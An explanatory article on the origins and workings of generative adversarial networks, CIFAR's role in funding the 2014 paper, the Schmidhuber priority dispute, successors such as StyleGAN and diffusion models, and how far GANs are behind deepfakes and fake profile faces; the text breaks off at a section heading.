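# Generative adversarial networks, CIFAR and deepfakes

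## Where did GANs come from, and what did CIFAR contribute?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system in which two neural networks compete during training, which teaches one of them to produce convincing fakes. Eight researchers at the Université de Montréal introduced GANs in 2014, partly funded by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organization based in Toronto. Within five years, GANs were producing photorealistic faces of people who do not exist, and journalists had already linked the technique to deepfakes.

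A neural network is a program, loosely inspired by the brain, that passes numbers through layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, determine the output. During training, an algorithm measures how wrong the output is and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Most of the best-known networks of the early 2010s were classifiers, which took in a photograph and produced a label such as "cat". A generative model instead learns from examples to produce new data resembling them. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2020) describes this more formally as learning the probability distribution behind the examples, from which the model can then draw new ones.

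A GAN does this with two networks. The generator turns random numbers into a sample, such as an image of a face. The discriminator receives either a generated sample or a real one and estimates the probability that it is real. Training pushes the discriminator's estimates toward the truth and pushes the generator toward samples that the discriminator gets wrong. *Generative Adversarial Nets*, the original 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, compared the generator to a gang of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Each side has to improve because the other does, until nobody can tell the fake notes from the real ones. The comparison is a good one, except that the generator never receives a real sample and learns only from the correction signal that passes back to it through the discriminator.

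Synthetic media means images, audio or video that AI has produced or altered, for any purpose. A deepfake is synthetic media that passes for a genuine recording or photograph, usually of a real person. An invented face on a video-game character is synthetic media but not a deepfake. Neither has to be made with a GAN.

### CIFAR and its program on learning

CIFAR was founded in 1982. Brain Canada's *Learning in Machines and Brains* describes how it appoints researchers at universities and companies as fellows of a program, who meet regularly across disciplines. The program relevant to GANs is Learning in Machines and Brains, which CIFAR founded in 2004 as Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto was its first director, and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal was involved from the beginning. In 2014, the year of the GAN paper, Bengio and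 Yann LeCun of New York University became its co-directors.

The program is still running. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* page lists renewals in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025. Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania and Timothy Lillicrap of Google DeepMind now direct it, Bengio chairs the advisory committee, and LeCun is an advisor.

Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University, told Jezer-Morton, writing in the university's newspaper, that her CIFAR fellowship gave her regular contact with leading researchers and let her take on riskier projects that ordinary grants seldom cover. In 2004, neural networks were that kind of project. Ian Goodfellow, the GAN paper's first author, recalled in an interview with Bauman (2025), *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, that as a Stanford undergraduate in 2006 he asked his teacher Andrew Ng why the introductory AI course didn't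 include neural networks, and Ng replied that they didn't work. At about the same time, Hinton was presenting a network that beat the leading rival method at reading handwritten digits.

### The party, the triplets and the second network

The same interview is the fullest account of how the idea arose. In late May 2014, the Montreal lab held a going-away party for Goodfellow and a colleague, Razvan Pascanu, who was leaving for DeepMind. Bauman gives the date as the 26th, and Goodfellow says that sounds right. Goodfellow had handed in his thesis and was writing a textbook. He had no plans to submit anything to that year's NIPS, the field's main conference, whose deadline was about two weeks away.

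Some fellow students asked him for advice on programming a generator that produced photographs in batches. They wanted to check each batch against the statistics of real photographs, comparing first the average brightness of the pixels, then the correlation between every pair of pixels, then the product of every set of three. Pairs alone capture little of what makes a picture look real, and the students hoped that triplets would capture more.

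Goodfellow objected that the method would need too much memory. A picture of a thousand pixels, roughly 32 by 32, contains about 166 million distinct triplets (1,000 × 999 × 998 ÷ 6). Storing one product per triplet, at four bytes each, takes about two-thirds of a gigabyte per picture, and training works on many pictures at once. In an earlier interview, The Batch's *Ian Goodfellow*, he recalled that a graphics processor of the time had about 1.5 gigabytes of memory, a limit that clever programming could not get around.

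So he proposed using a second neural network, the discriminator, to learn from the pictures which features matter, instead of listing them by hand. It would learn perhaps a thousand features in place of the billions of triplets. He had already considered using a network to score entries in a speech-synthesis contest, but dropped the idea because contestants could learn to exploit the quirks of a fixed network. GANs avoid this problem by continuing to train the discriminator along with the generator.

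Goodfellow's friends were unconvinced. They said that training one network was hard enough without training another inside the loop. Goodfellow now calls this a fair objection and says it is much of the reason GANs are no longer the leading method.

He went home and tried it anyway. He used classifier code from an earlier paper as the discriminator and reversed a copy of it to make the generator. The main new code was a few lines that reversed the learning signal and passed it back to the generator. He also kept the old settings. Finding settings that work normally takes dozens of trial runs, but by luck the first run worked. In two minutes, it produced recognizable digits like those in MNIST, a standard practice collection of handwritten digits.

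The popular version of this story comes largely from MIT Technology Review's *The GANfather* (2018), in which Goodfellow codes into the early hours and has his invention by the end of the night. He told Bauman that he stayed up for only an hour, and that the all-nighter came later, while he was writing the paper. His recollections vary on how long the training took, which he described to The Batch as "tens of minutes", but in both interviews he put the work at about an hour. He says the first digits are still in his Gmail outbox.

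GANs were a group effort, and Goodfellow stresses that everyone involved had been working on generative models for years. The day after the party he emailed the lab to ask who wanted to write a paper, and several people spent two hard weeks on it. Bing Xu trained the version that generated faces. Frédéric Bastien, a lab employee who was not an author, rushed out a feature in Theano, the lab's software library, and the team could not have finished without that feature. Five of the eight authors had published together the year before. Two others, Jean Pouget-Abadie and Sherjil Ozair, were visiting students from France and India.

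### What ties the paper to CIFAR

Two short notes link the paper to CIFAR. A footnote on the first page identifies Bengio as a CIFAR Senior Fellow. In the acknowledgments, Goodfellow and colleagues thank CIFAR for funding, along with Canada Research Chairs, a federal program that pays for professorships. They don't name an amount or a project.

The same paragraph lists the rest of the support. Compute Canada and Calcul Québec provided computing resources, and Goodfellow held a 2013 Google Fellowship in Deep Learning. The authors also thank Les Trois Brasseurs, the bar, for stimulating their creativity. (The name CIFAR turns up once more in the paper, in CIFAR-10, one of the image collections they used for training. That is a dataset from the University of Toronto and no evidence of who paid for the work on GANs.)

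CIFAR supported Bengio, and through him a group that had been working on generative modeling long before it succeeded, but it did not commission the GAN research. Goodfellow had told his lab that he was finished with research when the idea came up, and the two weeks between the party and submission were too short for a funder to commission the work. It is unknown how much difference CIFAR's money made to this particular paper. The case for CIFAR's importance rests on its support for neural networks over the preceding decade, when much of the field had dismissed them.

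A second author, Aaron Courville, also has a CIFAR title, but the sources cited here do not establish whether he held it in 2014. CIFAR's *Aaron Courville* biography calls him a fellow of Learning in Machines & Brains but does not say when the fellowship began. It gives 2023 as the date of a separate appointment as a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. He was a fellow before then, since McGill Reporter's *Six McGill researchers named Canada CIFAR AI (CCAI) Chairs* lists him as one while Bengio was still co-director. The 2014 paper gives a CIFAR title only for Bengio, so only one of the eight authors can safely be described as a fellow at the time.

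### Schmidhuber's claim to priority

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who made his career at the IDSIA institute in Lugano, Switzerland, has long maintained that the basic idea was his. Schmidhuber (2019) argues that GANs are a special case of what he called artificial curiosity, which he introduced in 1990. It also uses two networks. One produces outputs, such as the actions of a robot, and the other learns to predict the effect of each output. The first is trained to produce outputs whose effects the second fails to predict, so it maximizes the prediction error that the second minimizes. If the effect is defined as 1 when an output belongs to a given set, such as real photographs, and 0 when it does not, the predictor becomes a discriminator and the system looks very much like a GAN.

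The resemblance is real, but the mapping leaves out that a GAN's discriminator also trains on genuine photographs, which the generator did not make. A predictor that learned only from the generator's early attempts would get practically nothing but zeros and would learn little about what a face looks like.

His other precedent is predictability minimization, from 1991 and 1992. One network encodes data as several numbers, while a second learns to predict each number from the others. The first network is trained to make that prediction as hard as possible, which pushes the numbers toward statistical independence.

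This connection came up before the GAN paper was even accepted. In NIPS's *Generative Adversarial Nets* review file, an anonymous referee pointed out that the new system turned random numbers into realistic data whereas the old one turned data into something like random numbers, and asked whether "inverse PM" might be a better name. That referee thought the paper perhaps not yet strong enough for the conference. Another called the idea "seemingly novel" and recommended acceptance, while complaining that the work felt preliminary. The published version sets out three differences from predictability minimization:

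1. In a GAN, competition is the only training criterion. In predictability minimization it is an extra pressure on a network that is learning some other task.
2. In predictability minimization the two networks' outputs are single numbers, which one network tries to bring together and the other to drive apart. A GAN's generator produces something rich, such as a whole image, which becomes the discriminator's input.
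3. A GAN is a minimax game, in which one side maximizes a quantity that the other minimizes. The authors describe predictability minimization as an ordinary optimization problem, with one objective to minimize.

Schmidhuber rejects the minimax point. He says the encoder in predictability minimization maximizes the same function that the predictor minimizes. If he is right, that distinction disappears. The contrast between single numbers and whole images is more convincing, and it is close to the referee's observation that the two systems run in opposite directions. None of the three differences concerns artificial curiosity, which the 2014 paper does not discuss.

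Bloomberg Businessweek's *This Man Is the Godfather the AI Community Wants to Forget* recounts how the argument became public at NIPS in 2016. An hour into Goodfellow's tutorial on GANs, Schmidhuber stood up in the audience, spoke for nearly three minutes on the history of adversarial networks since 1992, and asked for comments on the similarities. Goodfellow answered that they had already corresponded about this, that he did not appreciate the public confrontation, and that he did not find the older work very similar. Much of the audience applauded Goodfellow, but the article also says that Schmidhuber is often right about who did what first.

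Schmidhuber's KAUST profile, *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, credits him with introducing the principles of GANs in 1990 and 1991 and describes them as "the basis for deepfakes". In June 2026 he published another retrospective on his Munich work. In a review of it, *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier (2026) concluded that the Montreal group behind the 2014 paper did not invent the broad idea of setting a generator against a predictor, but gave it a form that other researchers could reproduce and adopt. That seems about right, since Schmidhuber had two networks with opposed goals a generation before the Montreal group had a working method for making pictures.

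The field rewarded the recipe in 2024, when the conference, now called NeurIPS, gave *Generative Adversarial Nets* its Test of Time award, for papers from ten years earlier that have shaped later research. Belgrave, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*, counted more than 85,000 citations and called the paper one of the foundations of generative modeling. They made an exception and honored a second paper, on translating one sequence into another, which had about 27,000 citations. They did not discuss who had the idea for GANs first. David Warde-Farley gave the talk for the GAN authors and, by Goodfellow's account, dwelt on how many people the work had taken.

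## How does a GAN work, and how did it come to produce photographic faces?

The 2014 paper expresses the contest between the two networks as a single number, the value of the game. Let x be a real sample, z the random numbers that go into the generator, and G(z) the sample that comes out. D is the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, that a sample is real. The value is then

V(D, G) = average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

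The first average is over real samples and the second is over generated ones. The logarithms are natural. The first term is highest when D is close to 1 on real samples, and the second is highest when D is close to 0 on generated ones. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it.

Goodfellow and colleagues alternate between the two:

1. Draw a batch of real samples and a batch of random inputs, and run the inputs through the generator.
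2. Adjust the discriminator's weights slightly to raise V on those two batches.
3. Draw new random inputs and adjust the generator's weights slightly to lower V, leaving the discriminator alone.
4. Repeat.

The training procedure allows several discriminator steps for each generator step, but the team used one, the option that takes the least computation. Fully training the discriminator in every round would take too much computation and, on a limited dataset, would make it overfit, meaning it would learn quirks of the particular training images.

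### The best discriminator and the end of the game

Suppose the generator stops changing. The best possible discriminator is then

D∗(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data(x) is the probability of x in the real data and p_g(x) is the probability that the generator produces it. If a picture is three times as common among real samples as among fakes, the right estimate is 0.75. The formula follows from simple calculus. Each x contributes p_data log D + p_g log(1 − D) to the value, and that expression peaks at D∗.

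Take a world with only two possible pictures, A and B. The real data contain A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the generator produces each half the time. D∗ is 0.8/1.3, or about 0.615, for A and 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286, for B. The value of the game is

0.8 log 0.615 + 0.2 log 0.286 + 0.5 log 0.385 + 0.5 log 0.714 ≈ −1.285

The generator can lower this value by producing A more often. Once it matches the real proportions, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for either picture, and the value is 2 log 0.5 = −log 4, or about −1.386.

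With the best discriminator in place, the value equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the real and generated distributions are. The divergence is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise (about 0.051 in the example), so no generator can bring the value below −log 4. The game therefore has one optimum, p_g = p_data, where the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly.

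The proof has a large gap, which Goodfellow and colleagues point out. It assumes that training can adjust p_g freely and that the discriminator reaches its best after every change. In practice, training adjusts the generator's weights, which can produce only some distributions, and updates the discriminator one small step at a time. The published paper concludes that "the proofs do not apply". The first version, from June 2014, says only that a neural network introduces "multiple critical points", where training can settle short of the optimum. Both versions justify using such networks on the grounds that they usually work well anyway.

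### Two ways for training to fail

Early in training the fakes are poor, and the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. This leaves the generator with little signal to learn from, because the signal has to pass back through the discriminator's last operation, a sigmoid that converts a raw score into a probability. When D(G(z)) = 0.01, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the raw score is only 0.01 in size.

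"Generative Adversarial Nets" therefore trained the generator to maximize log D(G(z)) instead. The slope of that expression is 1 − D, or 0.99 when D is 0.01, so the signal is 99 times as strong when the generator has most to learn. The optimum stays the same, but the mathematics is less neat because the two networks no longer optimize the same quantity in opposite directions.

The other failure is mode collapse, in which many different random inputs produce the same few outputs. In the two-picture world, if the discriminator stays fixed at 0.615 for A and 0.286 for B, the generator does best by producing A every time, rather than the true 80% of the time. An updated discriminator then gives A about 0.44 and B 1, so the generator does best by producing only B, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. "Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) calls the collapse "the Helvetica scenario" and warns against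 training the generator too much without updating the discriminator.

### What the first GANs achieved

The team trained GANs on handwritten digits, on faces from the Toronto Face Database and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. To score a model, they placed a small bell curve around each generated sample and calculated how probable real images held back from training were under the resulting distribution. On digits the GAN scored 225, and the next best model scored 214. On faces the GAN scored 2057, behind the 2110 of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. The margins of error on the two face scores were 26 and 50 respectively, so their ranking is uncertain.

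Goodfellow and colleagues said that this way of scoring has high variance and performs poorly on data with many dimensions, such as images. They made "no claim that these samples are better" than those of existing methods, only that they were at least competitive. A year later, *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) described the natural images from the original GAN as "noisy and incomprehensible".

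### Making training stable

Image classifiers of the time relied on convolution, in which a small filter slides across the picture so that a pattern learned in one place can be recognized anywhere, but attempts to build GANs this way had failed. After a long search, Radford and his co-authors found DCGAN, a family of convolutional designs that trained reliably on several datasets. The networks learned their own way of enlarging and shrinking images, and had no hidden layers that connect every unit to every unit in the previous layer. They also used batch normalization, which rescales the inputs to each unit across a batch of examples. This proved critical because deep generators tended to collapse to a single output without it.

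DCGAN produced images of 64 by 64 pixels. For faces, the team searched the web for the names of about 10,000 people, downloaded 3 million pictures and cropped out some 350,000 faces. They also found that they could combine features by doing arithmetic on the generator's random inputs. They averaged the inputs behind three pictures of each kind, then added and subtracted the averages, and the generator produced faces with the expected features. Goodfellow told Bauman that DCGAN was "the corner of the hockey stick", the point at which interest in GANs took off.

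GANs still could not produce realistic images of varied scenes. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, had to use real photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, to illustrate what a good generative model trained on it would produce.

In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) traced much of the instability to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Real photographs and a generator's outputs each make up a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, so the two sets may barely overlap. A good discriminator then separates them perfectly, so V is 0 and stays at 0 when the generator improves a little. Their example is a pair of parallel lines, one of real points and one of generated points. The divergence is the same however far apart the lines are, and drops to zero only when they coincide.

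They replaced it with the earth-mover, or Wasserstein, distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. For the parallel lines, it is the gap between them, which shrinks steadily as the generator improves. In the two-picture world, it is 0.3 times the distance between A and B.

"Wasserstein GAN" renames the discriminator the critic and has it give a score instead of a probability. The mathematics works only if that score never changes too steeply as the image changes. The paper enforces this by clipping every weight in the critic to between −0.01 and 0.01. It calls clipping "a clearly terrible way" to do this and invites other researchers to improve on it.

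Within months, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) replaced clipping with a gradient penalty in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*. They showed that clipping drove critics toward very simple functions and made the learning signal explode or vanish in deep networks. The gradient penalty measures how steeply the critic's score changes at random points between real and generated samples, and penalizes the critic when the slope differs from 1. Aaron Courville co-authored both this paper and the 2014 one, and is listed in this one as a CIFAR Fellow.

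To test it, they drew 200 network designs at random and trained each with the standard method and with theirs. They scored the results with the Inception score, which uses an image classifier to reward pictures that are recognizable and varied. With a pass mark of 5, 189 designs passed with the gradient penalty and 42 with the standard method. They acknowledged choosing the range of designs to show off their method. On equivalent networks, the two methods produced about equally good pictures, so the main benefit was the freedom to try larger and more unusual designs.

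### From small pictures to large ones

High resolution makes a GAN harder to train because extra detail makes it easier to tell fakes from real images. To get around this, Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), mostly at the chipmaker Nvidia, first trained both networks on images of 4 by 4 pixels in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*. They then added layers that repeatedly doubled the resolution, up to 1024 by 1024, fading each new layer in gradually to avoid upsetting the ones already trained. The networks learned the overall layout of a face before its details, and often reached comparable quality two to six times faster.

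They also observed that mode collapse typically took only about a dozen batches and began when the discriminator overshot, after which the signals in both networks escalated. Rescaling the generator's internal signals at every pixel stopped the escalation. To encourage variety, they gave the discriminator a number measuring how much the images in a batch differed.

### How StyleGAN makes a face

Progressive GAN made sharp faces but offered little control over them. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, redesigned the generator and kept the discriminator unchanged. The new generator, StyleGAN, has two parts.

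The mapping network comes first. Its eight layers turn the random input z, a list of 512 numbers, into another list of 512 numbers, w. This helps because the distribution of z is fixed in advance, but real faces don't come in every combination of features. If the training photographs contain no long-haired men, for example, an ordinary generator has to bend the space of inputs so that no value of z produces one, and this tangles hair length with sex. The distribution of w is not fixed, so the mapping network can undo much of the bending. In the paper's tests, a flat boundary through the space of w separated faces by attributes such as sex more cleanly than one through the space of z in a traditional generator.

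The synthesis network then produces the image. It starts every face from the same learned 4-by-4 block of values and has 18 layers, two for each resolution up to 1024 by 1024. Every layer uses the list w as a "style". Each layer holds many feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record where some pattern occurs. To apply the style, the network subtracts each map's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by one number computed from w and adds another. The first two operations erase the effect of the previous style, so each style controls only one layer.

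This allows a user to take some layers' styles from one face and the rest from another:

| Layers | What their styles control |
|---|---|
| Coarse (4×4 to 8×8) | Pose, face shape, general hairstyle, eyeglasses |
| Middle (16×16 to 32×32) | Smaller facial features, hairstyle, eyes open or closed |
| Fine (64×64 to 1024×1024) | Color scheme and fine texture |

To keep the layers independent, the team generated up to 90% of the images during training from two random inputs, switching from one to the other at a random layer. Every layer also receives random noise for each pixel, which determines details such as the placement of individual hairs. Changing the noise rearranges the hair without changing the person's identity or pose.

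The training set, Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), was also new. Its 70,000 photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, all under permissive licenses, and paid workers weeded out occasional pictures of statues and paintings. It varies more in age, ethnicity and background than the celebrity photographs used for Progressive GAN, though its creators note that it inherits Flickr's biases. Training took about a week on eight graphics processors.

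The standard measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that an image classifier extracts from real and generated images. A lower score is better. On FFHQ, Progressive GAN scored 8.04 and StyleGAN 4.40. More than three-quarters of that improvement came from tuning, which lowered the score to 5.25 before the team added any styles. The tuning included longer training and, for FFHQ, a return from the Wasserstein loss to the log D(G(z)) trick of 2014, with a different gradient penalty. The style-based design accounts for the rest of the improvement and for the control StyleGAN gives over the image. FID does not directly measure whether a person would take a face for real, which later studies tested.

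StyleGAN2 was one of two successors to StyleGAN that removed visible flaws. StyleGAN's pictures often contained blobs that *A Survey on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) compares to water droplets. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, removed them in StyleGAN2 by redesigning the normalization step. StyleGAN2 also made it easier to work backward from a picture to the input that produced it, and so to attribute a fake to a particular network.

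StyleGAN3 addressed a flaw in how earlier generators handled motion. As a generated face turned, fine texture stayed fixed to the screen instead of moving with the head. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) traces this "texture sticking" to information about pixel position that leaks into the network, for instance from the borders of the image. The new generator matched StyleGAN2's FID but needed slightly more computation. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, lists FIDs between 2.79 and 3.67 for versions of StyleGAN3 trained on 70,000 images at full resolution.

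### Why diffusion models took over

A month before the StyleGAN3 paper appeared, *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) reported results that ended the GAN's lead. A diffusion model is trained by adding a known amount of random noise to a real image and having a network predict that noise. The error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. Because the network has no opponent, its target stays the same throughout training. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time.

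The two OpenAI researchers compared their model with BigGAN-deep, the leading GAN on ImageNet. At 256 by 256 pixels, the diffusion model had a lower, and so better, FID of 4.59 against 6.95. The larger difference was in recall, the share of real images that resemble something the model can produce, which was 0.52 against 0.28. BigGAN-deep's images of tench, a species of fish, tended to show a person holding the fish, while the diffusion model also produced the fish alone. Individual GAN images were still slightly more realistic by the paper's measure of precision, 0.87 against 0.82.

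On its own, the diffusion model had an FID of 10.94, much worse than the GAN's. It beat the GAN only after Dhariwal and Nichol added a classifier that nudges each denoising step toward a chosen label, which gives up some variety for realism. They also pointed out that GANs often collapse without carefully chosen settings, and that such drawbacks make them hard to scale up and apply to new kinds of data.

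Goodfellow likewise points to the burden of training a second network, which his friends had objected to in 2014. He also told Bauman that GANs played little part in the move to generating pictures from text prompts. Efficiency does not explain the shift away from GANs. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) found a diffusion model comparable in quality to StyleGAN-XL, a larger descendant of StyleGAN, but the diffusion model had four times as many parameters (675 million against 166 million). Diffusion models also usually took longer to produce an image.

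### Where adversarial training survives

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that GANs got a worse reputation than they deserved. They attribute mode collapse to the way an ordinary discriminator scores each image in isolation, which lets the generator succeed by pushing all its fakes just past a single boundary between real and fake. Their model, R3GAN, scores each fake relative to a real image, which in effect puts a boundary around every real example. Two penalties keep the discriminator's slope small near both real and generated images.

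They tested this on a dataset with 1,000 kinds of image. The generator produced all 1,000 with R3GAN's loss, but only 693 with the classic loss and the same penalties. When they applied the penalty only to real images, as in StyleGAN, training broke down with either loss. Because R3GAN's loss was stable, they could drop StyleGAN2's tricks and use a more modern network. On FFHQ at 256 by 256 pixels, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

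This is good evidence that the instability can be fixed in small models. The objection about scale remains, since Huang and colleagues had not tried R3GAN on large text-to-image tasks or on ImageNet above 64 by 64 pixels. For now, R3GAN may be best suited to specialized work with little data. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses it to generate time-lapse images of embryos.

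A GAN's lasting advantage is speed, because it makes an image in a single pass through the network. Diffusion models can take tens or hundreds of passes, and the computation grows quickly for video. Adversarial training is one way to reduce the number of passes. With only a few large steps, a network trained on squared error tends to produce a blurry average of the possible images, whereas a discriminator penalizes blur. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, DDGAN, a hybrid of the two methods, scored 3.75 in four passes, while an early diffusion model needed 1,000 to score 3.21.

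However, fast generation no longer requires a discriminator. On 64-by-64 ImageNet, DMD, a diffusion model compressed to a single pass, scored 2.62 against R3GAN's 2.09. In late 2025, Goodfellow said that GANs "haven't totally died", because adversarial training remains a component of many image generators.

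## How far are GANs responsible for deepfakes?

In *Fighting Deepfakes Gets Real*, a Fortune magazine article, Warner (2019) gave the usual account of where deepfakes come from. Warner wrote that GANs are the technology behind most deepfakes and other AI-made media, that some programmers saw them as a way to make fake celebrity pornography, and that in late 2017 a Reddit user called Deepfakes "did just that". In fact, the Reddit user did not use GANs, and it was doubtful even in 2019 that most deepfakes were made with them.

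### The face swap of 2017

*The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report from the Dutch security company Deeptrace, dates the start of deepfakes to November 2, 2017. That day, the Reddit user deepfakes opened a forum of the same name for putting the faces of famous women into pornographic videos. Reddit closed the forum in February 2018, but the code remained available on GitHub, a site where programmers share software.

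The Reddit user never wrote an academic paper about the method, but *MesoNet* (Afchar, Nozick and colleagues, 2018), which presents a detector for the videos, describes it. The method relied on autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses an image and a decoder rebuilds it. In the version described in the paper, the encoder compresses a small picture of a face from 12,288 numbers to a code of 1,024.

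The method trained one encoder on photographs of two people, along with a separate decoder for each person. Training compares every rebuilt face with the original photograph and adjusts the networks to reduce the difference. Because both people share the encoder, its code tends to record things that vary from picture to picture, such as expression, position and lighting. Each decoder supplies the fixed features of its own person. Putting the code for a picture of the first person into the second person's decoder therefore produces the second person's face with the first person's expression.

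The original deepfake program has no discriminator, and its network is trained only to match a particular photograph. Two surveys, *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020) and *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describe the program as one encoder with two decoders.

The mix-up with GANs is common even in technical writing. The 2021 review *Deep Insights of Deepfake Technology* lists an open-source face-swapping program as an example of a GAN and then describes it as two pairs of encoders and decoders. Ajder and colleagues called GANs the most popular way to make synthetic audio and video, and illustrated their growth with a count of research papers, which had reached a rate of 1,207 a year by 2019. That count measures research activity, and members of the face-swapping forums may have been using other methods.

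The limited evidence available suggests that most deepfakes were made without GANs, at least among face-swapped videos. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) describes a large collection of fakes that Facebook commissioned for testing detectors. The collection uses some of the most popular face-swapping methods of the time, and most of its swapped videos were made with an autoencoder. *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020) presents what it calls the dominant face-swapping program. By default, the program trains without a GAN, by measuring how much the rebuilt face differs from the original, as the 2017 program did. Neither paper surveys the fakes in circulation.

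### Where GANs did come in

Developers added GANs to face swapping to improve an existing method. The 2017 program compressed each face into a short code, which lost fine detail and left the result a little blurry. Afchar and colleagues note that a longer code did not solve this, because the first person's features then appeared in the second person's face. A discriminator penalizes blur, so adding one was a natural step. *Towards a New Science of Disinformation* (2022) describes a program called Faceswap-GAN, which kept the autoencoder and added adversarial training.

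Petrov and colleagues compared DeepFaceLab with and without a GAN and found that facial details were more realistic with one. The GAN was also unstable, as GANs usually are, and they relied on another component to limit this. They call GANs the "fundamental motivation" behind face manipulation, although their own program does not need one. GANs may have mattered more as inspiration for the developers of these programs than as a component of the software.

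Later GANs also reduced the work needed to make a fake. The 2017 method required training from scratch for each pair of people. Li and colleagues describe FSGAN as an early program that could swap faces without separate training for each pair.

DeepNude, an app released on June 23, 2019, used a GAN to turn a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Its anonymous creator told Vice, in *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman*, that he had built it on pix2pix, an open-source GAN from the University of California, Berkeley, that converts one kind of picture into another. He said he got the idea when he learned that GANs could turn a daytime photograph into a nighttime one.

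Vice's coverage on June 27 brought so much traffic that the website went down, and the creator withdrew the app. According to his own figures in a sales listing, cited by Ajder and colleagues, it had 95,464 active users in June. He sold it in July for $30,000 to an anonymous buyer. By then other people were distributing copies, and two new websites were charging for a version advertised as better.

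The third use was creating invented faces for fake accounts. A reverse-image search may expose an account that uses a stolen photograph by finding the original, but a StyleGAN portrait has no original to find.

In December 2019, Facebook removed more than 900 pages, groups and accounts connected to The Beauty of Life, or TheBL. *#OperationFFS* (Nimmo, Eib et al., 2019) describes TheBL as reportedly an offshoot of the Epoch Media Group. Graphika, a firm that studies online manipulation, had investigated part of the network with the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). Dozens of the fake accounts had AI-generated profile pictures, which DFRLab (2019) called the first large-scale deployment of fake faces known to the investigators. Many of the groups focused on US politics but were run partly or mainly by people in Vietnam. Many of the fake accounts did little except share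 TheBL's posts.

The investigators identified the faces by their flaws. WMAR, a Baltimore television station, reported that the pictures had the mismatched glasses and earrings and the odd backgrounds typical of GANs. Other accounts in the network used photographs from elsewhere online, sometimes of a person whose sex didn't match the account's name.

### Can people tell?

Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid published the best-known tests of GAN faces in 2022. Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces* gives the main results. In the first test, 315 people each judged whether 128 faces, drawn from a set of 800, were real or made by StyleGAN2. They were right 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Another 219 people, who received training and feedback, were right 59% of the time.

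In the third experiment, 223 people rated faces for trustworthiness from 1 to 7, and the fakes scored 7.7% higher on average. The difference is about a third of a point if a typical rating was near the middle of the scale. Smiles do not explain the difference, since more of the real faces were smiling (65.5%, against 58.8% of the fakes). Nightingale and Farid suggest that synthetic faces are closer to an average face, which people tend to trust.

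*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people with exceptional face recognition are better at spotting fake faces. The study compared 283 of these "super-recognizers" with 381 other people, using 80 faces from StyleGAN3 and 80 real ones from FFHQ, the Flickr collection. Some participants saw one face at a time, while others had to pick the fake from a pair of one real and one fake face. Separate groups did the same tests after about five minutes of training on flaws such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth.

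| Group | Fakes spotted, one face at a time | Correct choices, real beside fake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants, untrained | 30–31% | 42% |
| Super-recognizers, untrained | 41% | 54% |
| Ordinary participants, trained | 51% | 48% |
| Super-recognizers, trained | 64% | 64% |

Guessing would give 50% in the right-hand column. Untrained ordinary participants did worse than that, so they must have found the fakes more convincing than the photographs. The same was true in the one-face test after Gray and colleagues allowed for people's general tendency to answer "real". Training brought ordinary participants up to chance, and only the trained super-recognizers reliably did better.

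The test images may have made StyleGAN3 seem slightly better than it is, because Gray and colleagues left out faces with glasses, hats or other obstructions, which GANs often render badly. But a person setting up a fake account can also avoid such faces, and someone scrolling past a profile picture is not looking for a fake.

Convincing faces no longer require a GAN. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) based its finding on images from ChatGPT. The images showed people the viewers already knew, which is closer to what a deepfake usually does than a portrait of an invented person.

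### How common the fakes are

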